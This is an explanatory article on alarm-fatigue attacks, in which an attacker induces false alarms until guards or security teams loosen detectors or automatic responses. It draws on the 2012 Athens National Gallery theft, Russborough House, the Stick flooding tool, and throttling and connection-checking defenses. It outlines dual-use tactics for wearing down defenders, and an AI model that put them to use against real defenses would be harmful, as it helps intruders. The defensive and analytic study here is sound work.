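# Alarm-Fatigue Attacks: Provoking False Alarms Until Defenders Loosen Their Automatic Responses

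## What an alarm-fatigue attack is

An alarm-fatigue attack gets past a defense by repeatedly triggering false alarms until the people who run the defense loosen it. The attacker then carries out the real attack. The tactic exploits alarm fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many false alarms. Nurses, train dispatchers and plant operators develop alarm fatigue in their ordinary work, but here the attacker causes it deliberately. Thieves have used the tactic against buildings, and computer-security researchers have written about it since at least 2001.

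### From detector to response

A motion sensor in the hall of a house is a detector. It measures infrared heat, and the reading changes when a burglar or a cat crosses the hall. The owner therefore sets a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the detector raises an alarm. An alarm means only that something may be an attack. It might go to the owner's phone, so that the owner decides what to do, or it might start a siren. The siren is an automatic response, an action that follows an alarm without a new human decision.

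A company laptop works in much the same way. Security software on it records which programs start and which other machines they contact, and raises an alarm (an "alert" in computer security) when the pattern resembles an intrusion. The alarm goes to the security operations center, the team that watches an organization's computer alarms and decides how to respond. The team begins with triage, sorting alarms into those to dismiss and those to investigate.

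Some software also acts before the team has looked. According to Microsoft, its Defender software combines signals from devices, accounts and email into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the intruder controls, and then disables them or cuts them off. An isolated laptop loses every outside connection except those to the security services. Microsoft isolates a device only when the software's verdict meets a threshold of 99% precision, where precision is the share of alarms that come from real attacks.

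Owners can also write exclusions, rules that exempt a source, program or place from an alarm or a response. A cat owner might switch off the hall sensor but leave the upstairs one on. Microsoft lets customers exclude addresses from its automatic responses but advises against it because exclusions can weaken the protection.

Every alarm threshold is a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. A false alarm is any alarm that sounds when no attack is under way, whatever set it off. If the threshold is low enough to catch a slow-moving burglar, a cat will set off the alarm too, and raising it enough to ignore the cat may let the burglar through. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, write that nobody can eliminate both errors and that reducing one usually increases the other. They add that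 many organizations choose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's network produces 100,000 events a day (logins, file transfers, program starts), and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. On an average day, it raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is therefore about 1%.

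The general form follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When attacks are rare, precision depends mainly on f. Raising d to 100% would leave the precision in the example at about 1%. To raise it to one half, the company would have to cut f a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, which is also the share of events that are attacks.

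*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging its probability. The paper gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then assumes a small site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

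Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore all alarms if their precision was low, even with time to check each one. He had no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships.

Figures from working security operations centers look less extreme, presumably because vendors and analysts have tuned out much of the noise before anyone counts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking intrusions, repeats earlier estimates that a typical large organization gets more than 17,000 alarms a week and that over 51% of them are false, with some studies putting the share at 60% to 80%. Even at 51%, a team would face more than 8,600 false alarms a week.

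This background of false alarms helps an attacker, because a few extra ones do not stand out and the staff already expect to find nothing. The observation predates computer networks. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that an intruder should try an alarm system during a facility's normal operation, when the guards are more used to false alarms and so more likely to be lax.

### Why people authorize responses in advance

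A pre-delegated response is an automatic response that people authorized in advance because a human decision would come too late. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first access to further machines in the victim's network. The fastest took 27 seconds. A well-staffed team might respond within 29 minutes, but no analyst with a queue of alarms will respond within 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated protection and used its own data, so the average warrants some caution, but the argument for pre-delegation depends only on some attacks being very fast.

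*M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off of the access to another group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher attributes the fall to the first group's growing habit of installing the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds do not measure how long a defender has before the damage starts. The figure therefore gives less support than Google Cloud (2026) claims for its conclusion that triage at human speed is obsolete. Kutscher also reports that the median dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside before discovery, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Defenders need pre-delegated responses against attackers who move quickly, but intruders who stay for months have time to provoke false alarms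 until defenders loosen those responses.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. If it only reaches a screen, an analyst loses a few minutes. A false isolation cuts off an employee during the working day, and an air-defense battery that launches an interceptor at the wrong target can kill a friendly crew. At 99% precision, one isolation in a hundred hits a healthy machine, which most companies could probably tolerate. An attacker who can provoke isolations raises that share, and each false one leaves someone unable to work who then complains. So a handful of false isolations may well do more to turn a manager against the automatic response than hundreds of false messages in a queue.

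### The attack step by step

The attacker begins by doing something harmless that the detector cannot distinguish from an attack. This sets off an induced alarm, which is one that an attacker causes on purpose and that looks to the defender like a false one. The defender investigates, finds no broken window or missing file, and attributes the alarm to a fault or to chance. The attacker repeats this, perhaps the same night or over several weeks, and waits for the defender to loosen the response. The defender may raise the threshold, write an exclusion, switch the response off, or just stop hurrying to the scene. The attacker then carries out the real attack by the route that the defender has stopped guarding. The 2012 theft from the National Gallery in Athens followed this sequence.

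Any of these steps can fail. A defender who finds the cause of an induced alarm learns that someone may be preparing an attack. An attacker who cannot tell whether the defender has loosened the response must guess when to strike. This is easier to tell with a siren, since anyone in the street can hear that it no longer sounds. Loosening the response is also sometimes reasonable, depending on how much harm comes from responding to false alarms and from missing attacks. A defender can use a simple cost model to compare the two.

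Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, gave an early account of the tactic for computer networks. They compared it to the boy who cried wolf, although here the attacker causes the false alarms. They listed several uses of induced alarms and called one a "target conditioning attack". In this attack, the attacker gets an administrator used to some activity, which the administrator investigates and marks as a false alarm. The attacker later uses the same activity to exploit a real weakness. This is narrower than the definition above, which covers any final attack that the defense would have stopped before it was loosened.

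Three years later, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) described the attacker by its goal in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*. They were designing LOCKSS, a system in which computers at many libraries keep copies of academic journals and repair one another's damaged copies with little supervision, and wanted to know what such a system would have to survive. One of their five adversaries is the "Nuisance" adversary, whose goal is "to discredit the system by continually raising intrusion alarms". It does not try to damage anything or stop the system from working, but they wrote that its purpose might be to get administrators to disable or ignore the alarms as a prelude to other attacks.

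Rosenthal and colleagues imagined this adversary and did not report encountering one, but it is still a problem for their design. They concluded that no affordable system was likely to survive a large attack unharmed, and that designers should aim for systems that fail slowly enough for people to intervene. Administrators who have learned to ignore the alarms will not intervene, even if the system fails slowly.

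Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to provoke false alarms because defenders have already loosened their responses on their own. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on triage, describes analysts who cope with a constant stream of worthless alarms by writing blanket suppression rules or by skimming for high severity scores. Both habits leave blind spots that a capable attacker only has to find and use.

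### Evasion, flooding and hijacked responses

An attacker who evades a detector avoids raising alarms throughout, by staying under the threshold or by imitating ordinary activity, as the "Stealth" adversary of Rosenthal and colleagues does. An alarm-fatigue attacker first provokes false alarms until defenders loosen their settings. The two tactics overlap at the last step, because an attacker who exploits a newly added exclusion raises no alarm where the original settings would have raised one. They also overlap when a detector learns from experience. Axelsson mentioned the risk that an attacker might teach such a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, which would move the threshold without anyone losing patience.

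Flooding hides one real alarm among many others. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, a program that could trigger alarms in bulk (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008, *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*). A flood can fill a detector's storage or produce alarms faster than the detector can pass them on, and it can leave the analyst unable to pick out the real attack. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models how such floods affect people, under the name "informational denial-of-service". In its example, an intruder at a nuclear plant keeps trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the reactor's temperature, and the overloaded operators fail to respond to the temperature alarm in time.

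In a flood, the alarm for the real attack still sounds, but the defender lacks the capacity to deal with it at that moment. A flood is also easy to notice. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognize Stick, which imitated 450 attacks within two seconds. An alarm-fatigue attack may need only a few alarms, spread out, and its effect lasts after they stop because an exclusion stays in force until somebody removes it.

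The boundary is not sharp, however. Huang and Zhu point out that feints raise the share of false alarms and so worsen staff's existing fatigue. Measures against a flood of alarms can also loosen the defenders' response. Tedesco and Aickelin built a filter that discards alarms above a set rate, and on a recorded flood it cut 300,741 alarms to 696. They warn that a simple filter of this kind may help the attacker by discarding the important alarm, so theirs limits the rate separately for each step of a possible attack.

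Some attackers trigger an automatic response because the response itself does the damage. daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* summarizes a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, in which a researcher simulated the signals of a high-confidence attack to make Defender disable every account in an organization's directory, including the administrators'. An alarm-fatigue attack aims instead to get the response weakened or turned off, but the first kind of attack can prepare for it. A company that has locked out its own administrators has a strong reason to turn the feature off, and an attacker who counted on that would have needed only one false alarm, while a burglar might have to keep setting off sirens for a week. According to daily.dev, Microsoft recommends leaving the feature on and tuning it for each group of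 devices.

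## How attackers set off alarms without breaking in

An attacker who wants to wear out a defender needs an alarm they can set off from somewhere safe, such as a contact on an outside door or a network detector that inspects traffic from the internet. A sensor inside a locked vault is unsuitable because anyone who can reach it has already broken in. Defenders rarely change a setting after one false alarm, so the attacker must be able to set off the alarm easily and repeatedly, and be out of sight each time somebody comes to look. The alarm must also look like a fault or an accident, because a guard who finds a cut wire will be more suspicious the next time.

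Satisfying all four conditions at once is hard. Each extra alarm gives the defender another chance to catch the attacker or notice a pattern, and ten alarms in ten minutes look deliberate. An attacker does best where the equipment already malfunctions, because the defender then has a ready explanation for every alarm. The alarm equipment at the National Gallery in Athens was already malfunctioning in January 2012.

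### The theft from the National Gallery in Athens

According to the police account in Greek Reporter, the first alarm came at 19:58 on Sunday 8 January, the last day of an exhibition. Someone had forced an aluminium balcony door at the back of the building and left it closed. A guard checked, saw nobody and no sign of a break-in, and turned off the alarm. Several more alarms followed, and each time he found no one. He decided the system was malfunctioning and disabled at least one alarm.

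Early on Monday the thief came in through the balcony door and stripped the pictures from their frames. A motion sensor went off at 4:30. The guard went to investigate, saw a man running out of the building and chased him but didn't catch him. The police estimated that the thief had spent about seven minutes inside. He took Picasso's *Woman's Head*, a Mondrian painting of a windmill and a drawing by Guglielmo Caccia, and dropped a second Mondrian as he fled.

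The guard had therefore loosened only part of the defense. Artdaily's *Two Paintings by Pablo Picasso and Piet Mondrian stolen* (2012), which carries the Associated Press report, also says that the guards disabled at least one alarm and that a sensor in the exhibition area still went off. That sensor probably saved the second Mondrian, but it did not bring the guard in time to save the rest. In another Greek Reporter article, a police spokeswoman said the theft lasted from 4:30 to 4:37. If the sensor went off at 4:30, the guard took most of seven minutes to reach a room in the same building. An evening of checking false alarms may have slowed him down, but the timings are too rough to be sure, and Proto Thema's *Break-in at the National Gallery* (2012) puts the last alarm at 4:52.

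The accounts differ on other points too. Dawn (2012), a Pakistani newspaper, reported on the day of the theft that the alarms had come from various entry points and that the thieves had disabled the alarm system. An Art Crime blog post written after the trial says the thief opened one door six or seven times until the guard disabled the whole system, which is hard to reconcile with a motion sensor that still worked. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2021 that the thief set off an alarm at one door to draw the guard away and then took the pictures. That would be a diversion rather than alarm fatigue. The police account supports alarm fatigue, since in it the guard switched off an alarm he thought was broken.

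He had good reason to think so. Greece's public service inspector general reported on the theft in April 2012 and, according to Dawn, found that the gallery's alarms were faulty and tended to ring falsely because batteries were dead or missing. The gallery had not upgraded its security since 2000. Its guards had no radios and no training, the cameras did not cover several areas, and a three-day strike had reduced the staff. The inspector general also said the balcony door was unlocked, although the police had said the thief forced it. A thief might well have stolen the paintings from a gallery in this state without touching the alarm, so the case is weaker evidence that the tactic works than its fame suggests. It more clearly shows how easily people mistake an induced alarm for a fault when real faults are common.

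In 2021 the police arrested George Sarmantzopoulos, a construction worker, and he confessed. *'The biggest mistake of my life'* (Stoilas, 2021) reports his statement. He said he had watched the gallery for about six months and learned when the guards changed shifts and which of them smoked. He knew there was an alarm but had no plan for dealing with it. When he first moved the balcony door and heard a beep, he thought he would not be able to get in and went off to smoke. Twenty minutes later he tried again, stepped inside, closed the door and hid in a corridor. The guard came by and muttered something, which Sarmantzopoulos took to be cursing at an alarm that made no sense.

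He said he decided only then to make the guard think there was a technical problem. He opened and closed the door several more times without going in, and waited until four in the morning. Once inside, he crawled into a gallery and waved his arms to test whether the sensors were on. He heard no siren and concluded that the guard had turned the sensors off, but he had tripped some of them.

If this is true, the tactic takes no special skill, since a man with a hammer and a chisel worked it out in one evening. It also shows how much the attacker depends on feedback. Sarmantzopoulos could tell from the guard's muttering that the alarms were having the effect he wanted. He misjudged the motion sensors because of silence, and nearly got caught.

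The confession may not be reliable. A court found Sarmantzopoulos guilty in January 2023 and gave him a suspended sentence of six years, according to ANA-MPA's *Man receives 6-year suspended prison sentence for stealing three paintings*. He had said he destroyed the Caccia drawing, but an art collector told the court it had turned up for sale in Florence. The Art Crime blog asks whether such a bumbling thief would have spent six months preparing. His account of the alarms broadly matches what the police said in 2012, but by 2021 anyone could have read that in a newspaper.

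### A single false alarm at Russborough House

In May 1986, thieves needed only one false alarm to rob Russborough House, a country house near Dublin. According to Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter, they cut a pane out of a French door at two in the morning, set off an infrared alarm, and hid behind bushes outside. The administrator of the art collection checked the ground floor, found nothing suspicious and agreed with the police that it was a false alarm. An hour later the thieves returned and took 18 paintings, including a Vermeer, in six minutes. Time magazine also reported that the police searched the house and left, and that the administrator discovered the loss the next morning.

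A police superintendent told RTÉ (1986), the Irish broadcaster, that officers had checked the house thoroughly when the alarm went off, but he conceded that security had broken down somewhere. The thieves had left a hole in a glass door, so they did not really make the alarm look like a fault. They succeeded because the people who searched the house either missed the hole or did not treat it as a sign of a break-in. The thieves may have set off the alarm deliberately, or they may have tripped it by accident and then taken advantage of it, as Sarmantzopoulos says he did. RTÉ counted 17 paintings, but The Irish Times' *Stealing beauty* notes that the number varies between accounts. It names the Dublin criminal Martin Cahill as the man generally held responsible.

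The security writer Bruce Schneier recognized the Athens method as one he had described in his book *Beyond Fear*. In the comments on his post *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012), one reader told of a Swedish bank where thieves drilling into the vault tripped its vibration alarm six or seven times over a weekend, until the security company switched that part of the system off. The reader gave no source for this anecdote, but it describes an unusual variant in which the alarms that seemed false came from the real attack.

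### Why a network detector fires when nothing is wrong

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a header (the sender's address, the destination, the kind of service) and some content. A signature-based detector compares packets with a list of patterns taken from known attacks and raises an alarm when a packet matches one. Much of the early work on induced alarms concerns Snort, a free detector of this type. Signature-based detection is old, but many security operations centers still rely heavily on it, according to Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) in *Ruling the Unruly*.

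In a real intrusion, the attacker's computer opens a connection, the target responds, the attacker sends something harmful, and a vulnerable program on the target mishandles it. Around 2000, most detectors examined each packet by itself because that was fast, so they couldn't check whether the other steps had happened. A packet with the right features would set off the alarm even when it could do no damage because nobody had opened a connection and the target had no vulnerable program.

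According to Giovanni's *Fun with Packets*, the designers had thought of false alarms as accidents of ordinary traffic, which staff could filter out over time, and had given little thought to people who might cause them on purpose. Snort's patterns were also public, so an attacker could read exactly what would set it off. To test this, Patton and colleagues built a tool, which they never released, and used it to reproduce nearly all of Snort's patterns, several hundred in total.

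In some ways an attacker on a network has an easier task than a burglar at a door. Any computer that can send packets to the network can set off the alarm, and sending a thousand packets takes hardly more effort than sending one. The attacker also runs little risk of being caught, because a packet that needs no answer can carry a false return address. Patton and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use this to make somebody else look responsible. But it is harder for the network attacker than for the burglar to make the alarms look like a fault, because only a slow trickle of odd packets can pass for noise.

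### Stick and the FBI warning

Stick, the program behind the FBI's warning of March 2001, produced alarms far too fast to pass for noise. Coretez Giovanni of the American company Endeavor Systems wrote it to test how detectors behave under stress. He described the result as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". He argued that organizations hire few more people than they need for a normal load of alarms, so if 60,000 alarms arrive and one is real, nobody has the staff to find it. A flood in 2001 mainly affected people because, according to Giovanni, few defenders used automatic responses for fear of cutting off their own networks.

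On 7 March 2001 Giovanni announced on a mailing list that he would publish a paper first and the program a month or two later, to give detector makers time to adapt (preserved in Klemencic 2001, *Statefull inspection on IDS*). Eight days later the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center issued a public warning (Krebs 2001, *Intrusion Detection Systems*). The text, preserved in LinuxSecurity's *NIPC Alert*, describes a program that could flood a detector with false alarms from many random addresses until it stopped working. An intruder might then look for an unrelated weakness to exploit. The center said it was still checking whether the information was accurate.

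A news summary on LinuxSecurity quotes the view that the warning was "bureaucratic panic", because Stick was not yet public and its author was already working with security companies. *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'* (security curmudgeon, 2001), a post by the moderator of another list, reproduces a news article about the program and objects to the article's phrase "malicious coders", since the coders had shared Stick only with vendors. One of those vendors, Internet Security Systems, released two fixes for its detector and said that an attacker's bandwidth would limit the damage.

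Snort's author reportedly thought Stick posed very little risk. *Is Stick not dangerous?* (Habu, 2001) reports that a user then tried Stick against Snort and saw the detector crash after about 20 seconds. One user's test is not conclusive, but it suggests that Stick could disable a detector as well as overwhelm staff with alarms.

### Checking that a connection is real

Giovanni and Patton's group recommended much the same remedy, confirming that the events around a suspicious packet make sense. Most internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, in which two computers must complete a short exchange (the "three-way handshake") before either sends any content. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) compares this to a telephone call. Triggering an early detector was like picking up the receiver and talking without dialing. A detector that tracks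 connections ignores such packets, so the attacker has to find a valid number, dial it and wait for an answer.

Snort gained this ability in version 1.8. To raise an alarm over TCP, an outside attacker now had to send at least three packets instead of one, and to find a computer on the defended network that would respond. A firewall could prevent the connection. The attacker also could mostly no longer use false return addresses, because the target sends its half of the handshake to whatever address the packet gives. The remedy has lasted. In 2022 a contributor to Snort's mailing list called Stick an ancient tool, and explained that the rule language had since gained keywords that stop single packets from raising alarms (Tatistcheff (2022), in *Generating packets from Snort 3 rules*).

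But connection checking has limits. Some real attacks consist of a single packet, and some protocols have no handshake, so the detector must still judge those packets alone. More importantly, an attacker can open a real connection and send a real attack to a machine that is not vulnerable to it. The connection will pass every check, and the alarm will still look false to whoever investigates.

A defender can make induced alarms harder to produce by applying each pattern only to machines that the attack could harm. Tedesco and Aickelin give the example of attacks on BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, which a detector could ignore unless they target a server that does this job. But they note that an operator may want to know about an attempt on an ordinary workstation, even though it will fail. Ignoring such attempts discards a sign of an intruder.

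Patton and colleagues also suggested changing the matching method at random, so that an attacker who has read the rules cannot be sure of setting them off. They conceded that attackers would adapt and that this might not work for every pattern, because some may allow only one matching method.

### Throttling repeated alarms

Tedesco and Aickelin accepted that attackers would still be able to cause alarms, and tried to limit how many of them reach the operator. They used a token bucket, a standard device for controlling the flow of data. The system produces tokens at a fixed rate r and stores up to b of them. Each alarm uses up one token, and the filter discards any alarm that arrives when there are none left. In t seconds, the number of alarms that get through one bucket is therefore at most

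b + r·t

no matter how many the attacker sends. In one test they set r to 1 per second and b to 10, and replayed a recorded flood that lasted 80 seconds. The formula allows 90 alarms. The detector raised 300,299 without the filter and 109 with it, presumably because some alarms in the recording were of kinds that the filter did not cover.

In *Strategic Alert Throttling*, Tedesco and Aickelin kept a flood of alarms from using up every token by combining the buckets with an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take on a particular network. The graph is built from a scan of the network's weaknesses. For example, breaking into a web server might give an intruder access to the database behind it. Each step has its own bucket, so a flood of alarms about the web server doesn't use up the tokens for the database. Alarms that fit no step on the graph get a bucket for each pattern.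 The system also counts the alarms it discards, so the operator sees one alarm with a note that it was repeated many times.

The test of this version allowed two alarms a second and a stored burst of 20. The detector wrote about 1 megabyte to disk instead of about 475, and ran for 12.8 seconds instead of 18.5. The recording came from a hacking contest and was apparently the one used in the other test, because the packet rates are identical, so the two results are closer to a single experiment than to independent ones.

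Tedesco and Aickelin also measured only volume and speed. They did not hide a real intrusion in the flood to check whether its alarms came through, although they added the attack graph to let such alarms through. Their design makes this plausible if the graph includes the step the intruder takes. They assume the graph is complete, which is unlikely for a network that changes every week.

Throttling does much less against an alarm-fatigue attack than against a flood. A limit of two alarms a second allows more than 7,000 an hour. An attacker who triggers one every ten minutes, which is faster than Sarmantzopoulos seems to have worked, would stay far below that limit. The filter also treats all the alarms in one bucket as the same event. If an attacker repeated a harmless action fast enough to exceed the limit and then used the same action for a real attack, the alarm for the attack might only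 be recorded as an addition to the count.

### How often attackers do this to real networks

Researchers have shown beyond reasonable doubt that outsiders can cause false alarms on a network. There is much less evidence that intruders deliberately do this to security operations centers. Patton and colleagues, who named no victim, wrote in 2001 that it was difficult to say whether anyone was exploiting the weakness, though they thought it highly likely that someone would. The FBI's warning also named no victim, and described what might happen if somebody misused a program that its author was still lending to vendors.

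A March 2026 article in The Hacker News, a trade publication, makes the claim more confidently, saying that security teams increasingly report phishing campaigns that seem intended to exhaust them. Phishing emails are meant to trick employees into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. In the campaigns the article describes, the attacker sends thousands of crude messages, which employees report, and hides among them a few carefully written for people with access to important systems. Analysts under pressure spend less time on each report and dismiss anything that resembles earlier harmless ones. An investigation that should take five minutes can then take twelve hours.

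This is a credible account of how such a campaign would work. The attacker has the advantage, since a crude email takes almost no effort to send, while an analyst needs several minutes for even a quick look at each report. But the article claims that attackers have already done this, and it refers only to "red team exercises and incident reports" without identifying any. A red team attacks an organization with its permission, so its exercises show what is possible but are little evidence of what criminals choose to do. The article also recommends AI agents as the solution, which is a reason to want better evidence for the problem. Most of what it describes is flooding, which becomes an alarm-fatigue attack only if the decoys teach analysts to dismiss a type of message that the attacker uses later.

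None of these sources names an organization that loosened its defenses because an intruder had provoked false alarms. Experiments on human attention make the effect on staff plausible, but they cannot establish that intruders seek it. There may well be unreported cases, because a successful attack of this kind would be hard to recognize afterwards. The police in Athens had an empty frame and a guard who remembered the whole evening, but a company that discovers an intruder after several months has thousands of old alarms marked as false and a list of exclusions, each with a sensible reason recorded. Investigators would have to trace those alarms back to the intruder, and many companies will have deleted the logs by then.

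Intruders may seldom use this tactic, since exploiting a gap that an overworked team has already left is safer than spending weeks making a new one. The tactic makes more sense against a defense that works well and has few exclusions, particularly one that cuts off machines automatically, because the intruder may have no easier way in.

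## What repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them

A guard who has answered ten false alarms may walk to the eleventh instead of running, or not go at all. He may decide that the sensor is broken and stop trusting it. Or he may still trust the sensor but have too many alarms to check. Each of these could help an attacker. A slow guard gives a thief more time inside, and a guard who distrusts a sensor may switch it off, as the guard in Athens did. Too many alarms hide the real one, as in the floods described earlier.

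Psychologists call the slow responses and distrust that follow repeated false alarms the "cry-wolf effect", and have studied it in the laboratory, mostly with students. The laboratory results are fairly clear, but results from studies of air traffic controllers and of people who live with tornado warnings are more mixed.

### Answering only some of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task that required both thought and manual control. Each alarm combined a colored light with a sound from an aircraft cockpit. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% used an all-or-none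 strategy.

Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms look alike. A student who answers a random quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the true ones. If a missed emergency is bad enough to justify answering one alarm in four, it justifies answering all of them, unless there is no time.

This habit could help an attacker in a way that is hard for the defender to notice. Suppose a guard gets ten alarms a week, five of them real, and answers half of the ten. If an attacker induces ten more false alarms a week, only a quarter of the alarms are real, and the guard answers only a quarter of them. He still makes five trips a week, so neither he nor his manager sees any drop in effort. But if he cannot tell the alarms apart, he reaches an average of 1.25 real ones instead of 2.5.

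The experiment did not test shares of true alarms below 25%, though, and the untuned network detector described earlier had a precision of about 1%. People may not match their responses to a share that small and might instead stop responding altogether, as Axelsson expected security officers to do.

### Checking before acting

Some people answer nearly every alarm but check it first, which takes time. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates track a target with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Students had to work out its value, compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if the value went outside the range. The value went outside the range in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

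One group had no help. The others heard a spoken alarm, which either made no errors or was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one group and all missed failures for another. The last column of the table gives d′, a standard measure of how well a person tells failures from normal readings. Higher values are better, and zero is no better than guessing.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time | d′ |
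|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Gave false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Missed failures | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were checking the gauge before pressing the key. The students also agreed with 35% of the false alarms, so these checks often failed.

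The experiment tested a distinction from earlier research between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means leaving the monitoring to the detector while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. But they kept looking at it, and they tracked the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are obvious and annoying, so people conclude that the whole device is bad, regardless of which kind of error it makes.

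Defenders who distrust their detectors have less attention left for other work, which helps an attacker, but they may also look around more for themselves, which makes the attack harder. A guard who stopped trusting the sensors and patrolled the galleries all night would have been a serious problem for Sarmantzopoulos.

With about eight students in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. The students also knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen told them after every trial whether they had been right. Defenders who face induced alarms get misleading feedback, because every investigation finds nothing. The delay of about a second matters to a pilot but hardly to an office analyst, so only the finding that false alarms make people check carries over to computer security.

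Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. Both faulty aids in the student experiment were right 60% of the time, but only the one that gave false alarms was clearly worse than no aid, so the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors.

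The 70% figure refers to reliability, the share of all events the detector classifies correctly, including those for which it correctly raises no alarm. It should not be applied to alarm precision, the share of alarms that are true. The network detector in the earlier example classifies 99% of events correctly, but only 1% of its alarms are true. Its analysts may ignore it even though its reliability is far above 70%, but they still need it because nobody can read 100,000 events a day.

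### Air traffic controllers

Professionals do not always respond to repeated false alarms as students in a laboratory do. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 alarms from a system that warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The alarms came from five control facilities, and 47% were false. The study found that controllers at facilities with more false alarms did not respond to true alarms more slowly or less often, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alarm sounded.

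The comparison covered only five facilities, but an earlier government study had a similar result. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) used data from control towers, approach control and en-route centers, and found that when controllers acted, they usually did so before the alarm. Most alarms got no response, but this is not clear evidence of severe alarm fatigue, because many were so brief that the controller must already have solved the problem, or it had resolved itself.

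A large share of unanswered alarms in field data does not show that people have stopped caring, because some alarms need no answer. Allendoerfer and colleagues still thought that so many useless alarms might desensitize controllers, and recommended better ways to suppress them.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states and matched their answers with five years of county records. The share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. A lack of variation between counties does not explain this result, since some had no false warnings and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

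The residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of how often false alarms occurred were unrelated to the county figures. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act on a warning, which Lim and colleagues call counterintuitive. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings both remember the false ones and take shelter, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish whether this is the reason.

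An earlier survey reached a different result on the main point. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. A county's share of false warnings predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. The link to behavior is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of trust, because people can hardly have lost trust over false alarms they hadn't noticed. Counties with many false warnings may differ in some other way that also affects behavior.

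In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter used casualty records instead of surveys. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false warnings, after allowing for the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Casualties are a more serious outcome than survey answers, but Trainor and colleagues point out that they are a less direct measure of how people respond to warnings, because the records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Trainor and colleagues also report that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. The tornado evidence is therefore mixed, and any effect is probably weaker than the laboratory work suggests.

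### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how often the alarms come. The students heard 32 false alarms in 40 minutes, while a household may go months between tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues also note that the public gets no official notice when a warning turns out to be false. The students, by contrast, learned about each error within seconds.

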